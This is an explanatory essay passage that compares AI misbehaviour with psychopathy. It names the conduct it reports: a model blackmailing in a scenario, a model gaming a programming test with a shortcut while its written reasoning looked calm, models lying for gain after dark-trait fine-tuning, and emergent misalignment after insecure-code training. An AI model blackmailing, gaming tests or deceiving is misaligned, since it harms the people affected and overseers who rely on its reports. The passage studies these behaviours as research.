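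When the researchers weakened the pattern for "nervous" in the same experiment, blackmail became more common, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. Psychologists have often said something similar about psychopathic people, who respond weakly to threats, so this result fits the comparison with psychopaths better than the finding that calm made blackmail less likely. Strengthening "angry" moderately also led to more blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

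Anthropic also found the model gaming tests of its programming. In one task, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. After an honest solution proved too slow, it detected a property shared by all the test lists and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The program passed the tests but was useless for the real task. The pattern for "desperate" rose with each failure and fell once the tests passed. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Someone who read only that reasoning might have thought the model cold, despite the strengthened pattern for desperation.

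A language model that cheats on a programming test is closer to a student who has learned that only the mark counts. Many students who cheat have normal feelings, so the cheating does not show indifference to other people's suffering. It may not show a gap between knowledge and conduct either, unless the model realised that the user would object. Researchers can check this by recording what the model notices as well as what it does. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes such a design for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model works on a task that it cannot complete without editing a test it must leave alone. The researchers record whether it recognises the contradiction, whether it considers editing the test, and whether it does so. They can then distinguish a model that thinks "I must not edit this" and knowingly breaks the rule from one that was careless and never noticed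 the rule.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a study of taboo acts, comes closest to comparing judgment and conduct directly. It reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped people arrange them when it was working as an agent. The study presents this as a failure to turn moral judgments into action.

A more charitable explanation is that the model helped because the acts were harmless. A tolerant person may disapprove of what a friend plans to do with a dead pet but still help, since many people think that private choices of this kind are not theirs to prevent. The model refused every time in a comparison case where the user clearly meant to do harm, so it distinguished harmless wrongs from harmful ones. People usually describe psychopaths as indifferent to that distinction. A stronger test would measure how often a model helps with acts that it says will seriously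 hurt someone.

### Models trained or told to be callous

Lulla and colleagues trained each of seven models to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires about psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. They then asked whether the models would carry out the harmful act in a series of moral dilemmas. In half of the dilemmas, the harm would prevent something worse. In the other half, both utilitarians and people who believe in strict moral rules would consider it unacceptable. The models also played games in which they could lie for their own gain, or be honest to benefit another player while losing little or nothing themselves.

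| Extra training | Accepted harm that prevents something worse | Accepted harm that neither standard allows | Lied for gain | Were honest to help someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% | 34% | 80% |
| Psychopathy | 71% | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Machiavellianism | 71% | 54% | 48% | 74% |
| Narcissism | 68% | 40% | 54% | 60% |

Training on a psychopathy questionnaire more than doubled the models' acceptance of harms that neither standard allows. If the models had simply become more utilitarian, they would have accepted more of the useful harms but no more of these. Even without the extra training, the models accepted about a fifth of these harms and lied for gain a third of the time.

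Lulla and colleagues' conclusion that the trained models closely resemble antisocial people is too strong for psychopathy. In their human sample, answers to the dilemmas did not help to predict psychopathy scores once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as affective empathy. The models also seem to have learned a general kind of badness rather than psychopathy in particular, since they scored higher for Machiavellianism than for any other dark trait, even when trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic.

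A study that used instructions instead of extra training found the same thing. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes the study, in which Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues (2026) compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They told the models to be, for example, a narcissist or a deeply humane person, and gave them dilemmas designed for the CNI model. People with darker traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and so were the models' dark characters. But the characters' sensitivity was close to zero, lower than in any real group of people, and the models' psychopaths, narcissists, sadists and Machiavellians differed little from one another.

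Frank, the invented volunteer whose sensitivity to norms was only 0.2, can show how extreme this is. If his sensitivity fell to zero, he would act 60% of the time when the benefits exceeded the harms and 40% when they did not, whether a norm forbade the act or required it. People with psychopathic traits do not generally answer like this. The models were imitating the psychopath of popular belief, who has no conscience at all and is often described in the text they were trained on.

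Narrow training can make a model callous even when the examples are not about character. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and Lulla and colleagues summarise several studies of it. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write code with security flaws, or to give wrong answers, led to toxic behaviour that the examples did not contain. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions, and the models then produced hate speech and harmful stereotypes. Other researchers traced the change to internal features that represent a "bad persona". On this explanation, the training examples look like the work of someone careless or malicious, and the model starts to behave like that sort of person in general.

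None of these experiments on callous models tested whether moral knowledge survived. Lulla and colleagues asked what the models would do, but not whether the acts were wrong. The CNI results do not settle the matter either, because sensitivity to norms cannot fall below zero on that scale. A character who deliberately broke every norm would score the same as one who did not know the norms.

A model that is only following an instruction to play a psychopath almost certainly keeps its moral knowledge. The instruction does not alter what the model has learned, and without it the model will again explain why cruelty is wrong. Extra training does alter the model, but a few dozen questionnaire answers are unlikely to erase what it learned from an enormous amount of text. In emergent misalignment, moral knowledge may even help to produce the bad behaviour. Insecure code and hate speech have little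 in common except that people disapprove of both, so a model that produces hate speech after being trained on insecure code has probably learned to group them as things a bad person would do.

Researchers could test this by asking the altered models both what they condemn and what society condemns, as *What's wrong?* did with offenders. A model that had lost its moral knowledge would get society's views wrong too. A model would fit the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care only if it condemned a harm when giving its own view and then caused that harm anyway when it had the chance.
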